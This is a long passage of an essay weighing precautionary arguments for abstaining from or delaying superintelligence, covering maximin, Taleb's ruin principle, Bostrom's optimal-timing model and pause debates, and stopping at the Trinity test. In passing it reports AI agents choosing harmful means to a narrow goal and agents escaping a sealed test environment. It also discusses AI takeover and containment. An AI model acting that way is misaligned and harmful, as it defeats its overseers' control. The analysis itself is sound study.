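Superintelligence largely meets the condition about probabilities. The political theorist Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist could put a number on the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it. Estimates of the risk from superintelligence may be little better. However, someone who would accept a risk of at most 2%, and is sure that the true figure is between 5% and 90%, can reject superintelligence without using maximin. Maximin matters most to people whose range includes both acceptable and unacceptable risks.

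There could still be a case for precaution even if forecasts improved. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is pessimism about unknown probabilities. The other is a willingness to give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known, as many people do when they buy insurance.

Extinction is unacceptable, and so is permanent rule by a machine, at least to nearly everyone. But maximin compares the worst outcomes of all the options, so the worst outcome of abstaining has to be acceptable. It would not be acceptable to someone dying of a disease that only a superintelligence could cure in time, or to anyone if abstaining led to an existential catastrophe.

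### Is the threat realistic?

People who hold the incident view will mostly argue that the threat does not meet the condition of being realistic. They can accept that extinction would be unacceptable but deny that superintelligence is a credible cause of it, unlike a pathogen or a war. Hopster observes that scholars of precaution seem to agree at least that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. They agree much less about how to tell the two apart.

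The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by features such as coherence, precedent, analogy and precision. He adds that a plausible threat need not be probable. The technology view does fairly well on coherence, since nothing known about physics or computing rules out machines that outthink people. It has a small precedent in the Hugging Face breach, where AI agents chose a harmful means to a narrow goal, though no machine has ever taken over even a town. It does badly on precision, because nobody can describe the steps by which a superintelligence would take over.

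How demanding the test should be depends on the stakes. The philosopher Huw Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) in reply to a *Nature* editorial from the same year that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack. People who dismiss the danger from AI therefore need to be almost certain that they are right, and Price doubts that they have allowed enough for their own possible mistakes.

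This is a strong reason to investigate the danger, but a weaker reason to abstain. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders tests, but wants more evidence before opening the patient's chest. Price also suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Nobody can show that superintelligence would be that safe, but the same is true of many other things governments allow.

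Whether the threat meets this condition is therefore disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the true risk may be zero is too weak to show that the threat is unrealistic. To show that, they would need a good argument that people could keep control of systems much more capable than today's.

### Little to gain

The hardest condition to meet for abstention is that people care little about what they would give up. Gardiner thought climate change met it, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein thinks this is implausible even for climate change, since much higher energy prices would push people into poverty. He expects that giving up AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

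A different rule, minimax regret, takes such losses into account. It favours the option that keeps people's largest possible regret as small as possible, where regret is how far an outcome falls short of the best they could have had. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would add 40 years to everyone's life and an unsafe one would kill everyone at once. Someone with one year left and someone with 50 years left would then get different advice:

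| Years left without superintelligence | Regret if they abstain and it would have been safe | Regret if they build it and it is lethal | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 1 year | Abstain | Build |
| 50 | 40 years | 50 years | Abstain | Abstain |

Under maximin, the dying person would give up a chance of 40 more years to protect the one year they have left. That makes sense only if they care little about the 40 years, which is hard to believe. The table counts only each person's own years, so anyone who also cares about their grandchildren or humanity's future has more to lose from building advanced AI.

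Defenders of abstention reply that the relevant gain is only what superintelligence would add to the benefits of existing AI and ordinary research, so it is smaller than the total benefits of AI. They also argue that conditional abstention postpones this gain instead of cancelling it. If humanity could last a billion years, a 50-year delay would be one 20-millionth of that time. Such a delay matters very little on an impersonal view, but it could be an enormous loss on a person-affecting view, because many people alive today would die before the benefits arrived.

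In a more radical reply, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain, however large or strongly desired, could outweigh them. On that reading superintelligence easily meets the condition, but so does anything else with a realistic chance of causing extinction. Permanent abstention probably fails the condition as Rawls worded it. Whether temporary abstention meets it is disputed and depends on how long the delay lasts and whose interests count.

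This creates a problem for Gardiner's whole approach, because people who could avoid a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing would hardly need a philosophical principle to decide to do so. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the four conditions make the decision so easy that quite different rules lead to the same choice, which gives no guidance for harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* denies that any single rule could capture what cautious people do, and points to the variety of practices that sailors and other navigators use to stay safe. Gardiner's conditions are still a useful check. They show that the case for abstaining from superintelligence would be overwhelming if the technology's benefits were small, but that the case needs further support because the benefits are large.

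### Catastrophe and ruin

Sunstein's own principle doesn't require the benefits to be small. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends special precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible, and gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. All three reasons plausibly apply to superintelligence, so the principle covers it if the threat is realistic. But a precaution could be anything from an extra safety test to a ban, and these reasons don't show which to choose.

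A related principle for irreversible harm is more helpful. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that when regulators know little about how large or likely such a harm is, they pay for an "option", the ability to prevent the harm once they know more. MIRI's off-switch is such an option. So is temporary abstention, because people can still build a superintelligence later but may be unable to get rid of one once they have built it.

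The value of waiting can be worked out with invented numbers. Let a safe superintelligence be worth 50, a lethal one −1,000 and the present state of the world 0, and suppose there is a 10% chance that it would be lethal. Building it now is worth

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55

on average, so never building it would be better. Now suppose that ten years of research would reveal whether it was safe, and that the delay would reduce the gain from 50 to 40. Waiting, and then building only if it is safe, is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, which beats both. The advantage disappears if the research reveals nothing, because people would then face the same bad gamble ten years later. The option is therefore worth buying only if people can learn about superintelligence without building one, which is a matter of dispute.

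Waiting also does irreversible harm, since someone who dies during the ten years can't benefit from a cure at the end of them. Sunstein is correspondingly careful about maximin. According to the publisher's description of *Averting Catastrophe*, he thinks the rule "may be necessary" when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb is much less willing to make trade-offs. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve the principle for what they call ruin, meaning harm that is both systemic and irreversible. A gambler can keep playing after losing some money, but not after losing all of it. Where ruin is possible, they think that the people proposing an activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe,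 and that no benefit can make up for failing to do so.

Taleb and colleagues applied this test to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and researchers understand them fairly well, so ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is enough as long as nuclear power stays small in scale. Genetically modified crops can spread and interbreed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate them again, so Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on the crops.

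Superintelligence fits this description better than the crops do. If the threat is realistic, the harm would be systemic and irreversible, because software can copy itself around the world in seconds and no one could undo extinction or a permanent takeover. By contrast, a program that reads hospital scans can make mistakes that kill patients, but those mistakes don't spread by themselves, and the hospital can switch the program off.

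Taleb and colleagues argue that no benefit can compensate for even a tiny chance of harm that lasts forever, because such harm is infinite and any benefit is finite, as in Pascal's wager. But humanity will die out eventually, so the loss from dying out early is finite, however vast. And if the loss were infinite, even the smallest chance that abstaining led to extinction would make abstaining infinitely bad too, so the calculation could not favour either choice.

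The record of such arguments is also a reason to treat them with caution. Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, once popular examples of where to apply maximin, now "look badly out of date". Taleb and colleagues had already argued that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safe. But everyone knows the gun in Russian roulette is loaded, whereas people disagreed about whether the crops carried any risk of catastrophe, as they do about superintelligence.

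Taleb and colleagues make a better point about alternatives. Supporters of genetically modified crops cited "golden rice", which scientists had modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. They replied that people could get the vitamin in other ways, such as from fortified food. The more of a technology's benefits people can get by safer means, the less they lose by giving it up. The loss from giving up superintelligence therefore depends partly on how many of the hoped-for cures scientists could find with the AI they already have.

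### The danger of abstaining

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything, including precaution. Regulations have risks too, so a rule against all risky actions would also rule out the regulations. Abstaining from superintelligence could be catastrophic in at least two ways. Humanity might die in a pandemic or war that a superintelligence would have prevented, or the authority that enforced the ban might create an inescapable dystopia.

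Defenders of precaution often reply that it should cover only risks above some minimum level of evidence. Steel points out that this doesn't help if the evidence that the precaution is itself dangerous also reaches that level. Another reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel objects that a government also acts when it passes a regulation, and is responsible for the harm that follows. His objection is weaker for a company that only declines to build something than for a government that stops others from building it.

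Steel's own solution is to require that a precaution be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it does not also count against it, and efficient if it is the least burdensome of the consistent ones. A rule as loose as "avoid anything that might possibly cause an existential catastrophe" fails the consistency test because it rules out both building superintelligence and abstaining from it. The remedy is to make the rule require more evidence until it rules out only one of them.

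Whether abstention then passes depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that each year without superintelligence carries a 0.02% chance of an existential catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented. Abstaining for 20 years would add about 0.4 percentage points to the total risk. If researchers used that time to cut the risk from superintelligence from 5% to 2%, the delay would be well worth it. But over 1,000 years of abstention at the same yearly risk, the chance of such a catastrophe would reach 18%, and a rule strict enough to forbid a 5% risk would forbid abstention too. People may find other ways to reduce the yearly risk, but the example shows why precaution supports temporary abstention much more strongly than permanent abstention.

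The means of enforcement matter as well. Steel gives pre-emptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as an example of what precaution cannot justify if no version of the principle recommends it consistently. A nuclear power that bombed another's data centres to enforce a ban would risk one catastrophe to prevent another. Taleb and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prefer removing a source of danger to adding an intervention, because interventions often create new dangers. Not building advanced AI fits this preference, but a worldwide system for monitoring computers would itself be a very large intervention.

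Temporary abstention probably passes the consistency test if the enforcement is peaceful and limited. Whether it passes the efficiency test is more disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that limiting what AI systems can reach, and strengthening the likely targets, is far less burdensome than giving up the technology. If these measures protected people equally well, abstention would fail the efficiency test. People who hold the technology view reply that a less burdensome precaution is not an adequate substitute if a superintelligence could get past it.

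The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more technical charge of inconsistency in 2006, when he proved that even a modest precautionary rule contradicts a set of other requirements for rational choice. The rule is to prefer the option that is clearly less likely to end in a "fatal" outcome, when the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. One of the requirements is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly offset a lower chance of the best outcome. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects that requirement, because the reason for calling an outcome fatal is that no benefit can compensate for it.

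The reply works, but anyone who accepts it would have to refuse any real increase in the risk of extinction, whatever humanity got in return. Aaronson plainly thinks a large enough benefit would justify some added risk, and most people probably agree, even if they would accept much less risk than he would.

### Imaginary dooms

If a possible catastrophe is enough reason to stop a technology, people could stop any technology by imagining a catastrophe it might cause. Someone might claim that a new radio telescope will attract hostile aliens, and nobody could prove otherwise. Critics of precaution sometimes use the Loch Ness monster to make this point. Taleb and colleagues answer that the monster, if it exists, could harm people only around Loch Ness, so there is no risk of ruin. Their answer doesn't apply to the telescope, because hostile aliens might harm everyone.

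A better answer is that imagined disasters cancel out when there is no evidence for them. If someone can imagine that the telescope attracts aliens, someone else can imagine that it gives us the only warning of their approach, and neither story is a reason to act. Precaution requires some reason to believe one story more than its opposite. For superintelligence, there are such reasons on both sides. Supporters of the technology view have arguments about goals and power, and their opponents can point to real pandemics and wars that AI might help prevent.

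Real warnings also tend to come with a mechanism that people can examine. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials were "appalled" by the advice to delay, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. According to Price, NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 launches, and its engineers at about one in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

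Price acknowledges that the warnings about AI are less direct than the shuttle engineers' warnings. Those engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence, and leading AI researchers disagree about the danger. The evidence about superintelligence therefore falls somewhere between the evidence about the seals and the evidence about the aliens. The mechanism is specific enough to investigate, and parts of it have appeared in tests, but no one can calculate the outcome.

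### Conditions for giving up a technology

Precaution is a good reason to give up a technology, rather than just regulate it, to the extent that the technology meets these conditions. If it clearly fails one of them, people should look for a milder or shorter measure than abstention.

1. **Ruin:** The worst outcome would reach everyone, and nobody could undo it.
2. **A credible mechanism:** Evidence or a well-tested argument explains how the technology could cause that outcome, and makes it more believable than the opposite story.
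3. **No reassuring estimate:** Nobody can reliably show that the probability is low enough to accept, given that the same reasoning may permit a whole series of risks.
4. **A bearable loss:** People can do without the benefits, get most of them in a safer way, or wait for them.
5. **Consistency:** Giving up the technology, and enforcing that decision, would not create a comparable danger by the same standard of evidence.
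6. **No cheaper protection:** Less costly precautions would leave people much less safe.

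## What abstention would cost

Whether people could bear to go without superintelligence depends on how much it would help them and what would happen to them without it. Everyone alive today will die, most within a few decades, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. The most developed argument against abstention starts from this fact and comes from Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to make people worry about superintelligence.

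### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. With it, the patient might die on the operating table but might also gain many healthy years. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, the patient is still in danger after refusing surgery. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom remarks that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day.

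He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

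(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The limit is this high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, perhaps because ageing turned out to be incurable, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%. All these figures are far above the 2% that Aaronson would accept.

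The calculation also treats a year of life a thousand years from now as worth as much as next year. Elsewhere, Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year. With that discount, his formulas give a limit of about 44% instead of 97%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Someone who cared only about their expected years of life would be indifferent to that bet.

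Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in the formula could be taken as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. By that formula, a launch would be justified even if it were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. If nobody knew beforehand who would survive, each person would have the same prospects as in a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would surely find this launch monstrous, which suggests they care about more than their own life expectancy.

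Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. According to a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too but left it out for length, and working out the best date overall would require considering other important factors. The comparison with "never" also doesn't apply to most supporters of abstention, because they want to wait.

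### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model compares launching advanced AI to an operation that a patient can postpone in the hope of a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, so they have 40 years left on average, while safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch by a constant fraction each year. Under the model, people should wait as long as the extra safety is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime.

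Here are some of the delays that maximise the life expectancy of people now alive:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
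| 99% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If research removes 99% of the risk each year, only 0.5% remains after one year, and waiting longer gains little. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the first year lowers it from 50% to 49.5%, which isn't worth the deaths of 2.5% of the population. Rates between these extremes can justify long delays. At 10% a year, the first year lowers the risk by five percentage points, and the following years lower it by enough to justify waiting for almost a decade.

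The advice to launch at once when progress is slow is sensitive to the discount rate, however. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. With no progress, it changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is built. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real one, they can probe it, run it under tight constraints and use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress for weeks or months, slower progress for another year or so, and then diminishing returns. A pause is therefore worth most after the system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few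 years, and it can be worth speeding up the earlier work to reach that stage sooner.

This advice assumes that people can control a finished AGI while they study it. Someone who holds the technology view will doubt that, since the danger might begin as soon as the system exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment meant to be sealed, and they were much weaker than the systems Bostrom has in mind. If a laboratory can't safely contain the system, the best time to pause is before building it, even though research is slower then.

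Using safety tests to decide when to launch could work better than setting a fixed date. In Bostrom's model, more dangerous systems are more likely to fail the tests, so people launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. He assumes the tests can identify a terrible system but can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

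All of this depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Gan examines the consequences of this uncertainty with a model of a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and the development of stronger AI. The model's numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe along the way.

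Suppose a regulator promises to keep the risk near 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year. By the end, safety research would have to cut the danger to about one fifty-seventh of what it would otherwise be, or halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises. If it is as productive as assumed, the least costly policy that keeps both promises starts with 7.5 months of nothing but safety research, and customers lose only about 4% of the value of five years of AI services.

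How much people would lose by waiting also varies. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so Bostrom thinks an earlier date is usually in their interest. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay. The opposite follows if a life is more or less complete at about 70, since most of the 1,400 years would add little and the young would have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this idea, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but we can infer little from it about how much anyone would value a thousand extra years.

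### The same facts on two moral views

An invented example shows how much depends on whose lives count. Suppose that the risk of a launch killing everyone starts at 20% and shrinks continuously at a rate of 10% a year. After *t* years it is

*p* = 0.2 × e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>

Start with a person-affecting view that counts only the life-years of people now alive, with Bostrom's figures of 2.5% yearly mortality before the launch and 1,400 years of life expectancy after it. Waiting lowers the risk at first by about two percentage points a year, and 2% of 1,400 years is a gain of 28 years per person. But 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, and every one of them loses an 80% chance of 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that is also 28 years. Since people are alive while they wait, they get one year back, so the net loss is 27. Waiting is only just worth it, and it stops being worth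 it when the gain and the loss are equal:

0.1*p* × 1,400 = 0.025 × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 − 1

The solution is *p* = 19.4%. The risk falls from 20% to 19.4% in

*t* = ln(0.2 ÷ 0.194) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 0.3 years

or between three and four months.

Now consider someone with an impersonal view, who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch would end this risk. Humanity's chance of survival is then

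e<sup>−0.001*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*)

A year of waiting still reduces the risk of the launch by 0.1*p*, but the loss is now only a 0.1% chance that humanity dies out in a year when a launch might have saved it. These are equal when

0.1*p* = 0.001 × (1 − *p*)

so *p* = 0.99%, and the risk takes about 30 years to fall that far. The technology and the rate of safety progress are the same in both calculations. The best delay is a hundred times longer because many people die every year, but humanity very probably doesn't.

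| Delay | Average years of life for people now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120 | 80.0% |
| 0.3 years | 1,120 | 80.6% |
| 5 years | 1,090 | 87.4% |
| 10 years | 1,019 | 91.7% |
| 30 years | 676 | 96.1% |
| 100 years | 152 | 90.5% |

The two views conflict less over short delays than the gap between their best dates suggests. A five-year delay reduces the expected years of life of people now alive by less than 3% and removes more than a third of the danger to humanity. Someone who gives weight to both views might therefore choose to wait for about a decade. Under both views, a delay of a century is worse than one of 30 years.

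Bostrom's assumed mortality rate also overstates the harm of a short delay. A constant 2.5% a year gives people 40 more years on average, but real deaths come mostly in old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the first year of waiting would take about 8 years of life from each person on average instead of 27, for the same gain of 28. The best delay for people now alive would then be roughly ten years instead of 0.3, so much of the urgency in the first calculation came from an unrealistic mortality assumption. The impersonal view still favours waiting about three times as long.

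### Lives that do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even if the settlers were ordinary biological humans. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom concluded that it would be worth waiting more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. In the example above, a 30-year delay reduces the risk by 16 points.

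The same paper concluded that people who care only about those who exist or will exist anyway should put more weight on speed, because they want people now alive to survive long enough to benefit. Bostrom's 2026 paper is therefore less of a reversal than it may seem.

Utilitarians might object to his argument for safety. It treats an AI takeover like an asteroid strike that leaves nobody alive, but the AIs would survive a takeover and might build a vast civilisation of their own. If they could be happy, or could have whatever else makes a life worth living, an impartial observer shouldn't dismiss their civilisation because its members aren't human. On this view, the usual case for delay rests on a preference for our own species. The people alive at the time would still lose everything in a takeover, but if the risk is modest, their interests favour launching fairly soon.

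The force of this objection depends on how much value would survive. If, in the same example, a civilisation run by AIs were half as valuable as a human one, losing humanity to AI would be half as bad, and the best delay would fall from 30 years to 23. If the AIs preserved 90% of the value, the best delay would be seven years, and an immediate launch would be best only if they preserved more than 95%. Nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious or would care about anything worthwhile. An AI that covered the planet with paperclip factories would preserve nothing of value, and one that created minds to use them cruelly might be worse than nothing. The objection is a good reason to specify what humanity's survival is supposed to protect, but only great confidence in the AIs' values would remove the case for delay.

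### What might happen in the meantime

Waiting makes sense only if nothing else is likely to destroy humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) separates state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come from a single event such as the launch of a superintelligence. Delay can reduce the step risk from AI, but it adds to the state risks that a safe superintelligence would have ended. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. If so, delay reduces total risk as long as the other risks add less than about one percentage point a year.

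Natural disasters pose far less risk than that. McAleese cites Ord's estimate that all natural risks, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, together amount to about one in 10,000 per century. If these were the only background risk in the example above, the best delay on the impersonal view would be about 99 years instead of 30. At a background risk of 1% a year, it would be only eight years. A risk that high could come only from human activity, particularly war and new technologies such as synthetic biology.

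AI itself might raise the background risk. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or destabilise politics. If so, pausing at that stage would prolong the danger. But the measures that follow from the incident view, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would reduce these risks. They would make waiting safer, so anyone who wants a long delay has an extra reason to support them.

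The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make a more general argument against standing still in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing while some risk remains, that risk continues forever and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. If further progress instead doubled the risk for a century and then nearly eliminated it, humanity's chance of surviving would be about 82%, or 90% if the dangerous period lasted half as long.

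The risk might fall because new technologies protect people, or because richer societies spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the second pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

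This is a strong argument against stopping all technology forever, but a weaker one against abstaining from superintelligence. The result applies when all technology advances faster, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that differential technological development may be safer. They also treat risky experiments separately. If each new technology carries a fixed risk of catastrophe when people first develop it, developing it sooner doesn't change the risk, and never developing it avoids the risk. Superintelligence looks more like such an experiment than a general level of technology. Abstention would still make us less safe if superintelligence were the only way out of the dangerous period, but the model doesn't show that it is.

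### How much risk growth is worth

Superintelligence could make people much richer as well as healthier, and economists have asked how much risk this would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who can use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

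Suppose that a year of life today is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and that each doubling of income adds 0.7. A person with a hundred times today's income would then have about 10.6 units a year, and it would be worth accepting a 43% risk of extinction to get there. Now suppose instead that the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on. Wellbeing could then never rise above 7 units a year, and even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk of more than 14%. These numbers are invented, but economists disagree about which pattern is closer to the truth.

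*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar result for AI that makes people richer but raises the risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster than in the first pattern, the planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much the AI speeds up growth. Otherwise, the tolerable risk is much larger and depends more on the speed of growth.

According to Bostrom's summary, Jones found that the tolerable risk of extinction rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. Longer life adds years in which to enjoy an income, and those years may still be valuable when more money no longer is. Wealth alone is therefore a poor reason to risk extinction, and the case against waiting depends mostly on AI's medical benefits.

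### Preferences and cures

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström describes the position that Bostrom's paper supports as abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, says nothing about consent, and measures people's good almost entirely by their wellbeing, although they also have preferences about other things. Häggström imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that most would find the question absurd and that few would say even 1%.

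Bostrom considers people's concern for others but thinks it roughly cancels out. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. Häggström points out that this covers only people alive now. Many people want humanity to continue after their death, and no living person's preference for speed cancels that wish. If they would give up some of their own expected years for it, even a calculation that counts only existing people should include their wish, and the best delay becomes longer.

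Häggström also suspects that Bostrom's disclaimers let him deny responsibility for a reckless recommendation. This worry is about how people will use the paper and doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is reasonable, because "risky surgery" is much easier to remember than the list of things the paper leaves out.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the choice Bostrom starts with, calling "now or never" a false dichotomy. They say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They would look for cures through ordinary biomedical research and narrow AI. For people who will die before the cures arrive, they suggest preserving the brain until medicine can revive the person. They think these methods give sick and dying people better odds than superintelligence does.

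That conclusion follows easily if a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as they believe, but it is much less obvious if the risk is 5%. Nobody has revived a person from a preserved brain or knows whether it will ever be possible. Ordinary research would also have to achieve a great deal to change Bostrom's comparison between now and never. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 93%.

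Better medicine matters far more to the choice of when to develop AGI. Bostrom gives the example of a confident forecast that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without AGI. People could then wait 50 years for safety research while running the same risk of death as they now run in less than ten. With progress against ageing, people now alive would therefore lose much less by abstaining, and their interests would conflict less with those of future generations.

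### Whether a halt would end

Every benefit of waiting depends on someone eventually deciding to end the wait. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points to the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing, and says it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them. It argues that there is a considerable chance a pause in AI would become an indefinite ban in practice, even if nobody intended one.

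Bostrom describes two ways a launch could be postponed endlessly. First, people tend to put off an immediate risk even after deciding to take it, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water, so they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Second, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer a delay of some decades. By the time those decades have passed, others with their own reasons to wait will have replaced them. Bostrom expects that competition would usually prevent this, but a single international authority would have no competitors.

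Bostrom also warns that a halt could make the eventual restart more dangerous. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the halt, AI could advance suddenly once development resumed, giving society no chance to get used to systems of intermediate strength.

*AI pause can be the best course of action* accepts that restarting development might be politically difficult, but argues that supporters should be judged by the best pause they could realistically achieve, not by one that makes no attempt to limit the side effects. They could ask for a law that expires unless legislators renew it, for instance, or for a published safety standard that ends the halt when developers meet it. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a pause would be careless, but legislators can renew a law indefinitely, and developers might never meet the standard.

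Waiting can be worthwhile even if it carries some risk of a permanent halt. In the example with an initial risk of 20%, launching at once gives humanity an 80% chance of a long future, and a 30-year delay gives it 96%. If a permanent halt were as bad as extinction, the delay would still be better as long as the chance of never restarting was below about 17%. People who think humanity could flourish without superintelligence could accept a higher chance.

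## Other technologies judged by the same conditions

In 1974 biologists paused a promising line of research because they thought it might be dangerous, and seven months later they agreed on rules for resuming it. Physicists who feared a far worse disaster in 1945 carried on. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent anyone from ever building a mirror bacterium, an organism that might threaten much of life on Earth. These cases test the conditions for giving up a technology well because each time people had to judge a danger that nobody had observed.

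### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Some of its physicists had worried since 1942 that the heat of the explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Light nuclei fuse if they are hot enough, and fusion releases more heat, so if the bomb made some nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, these might make others fuse too.

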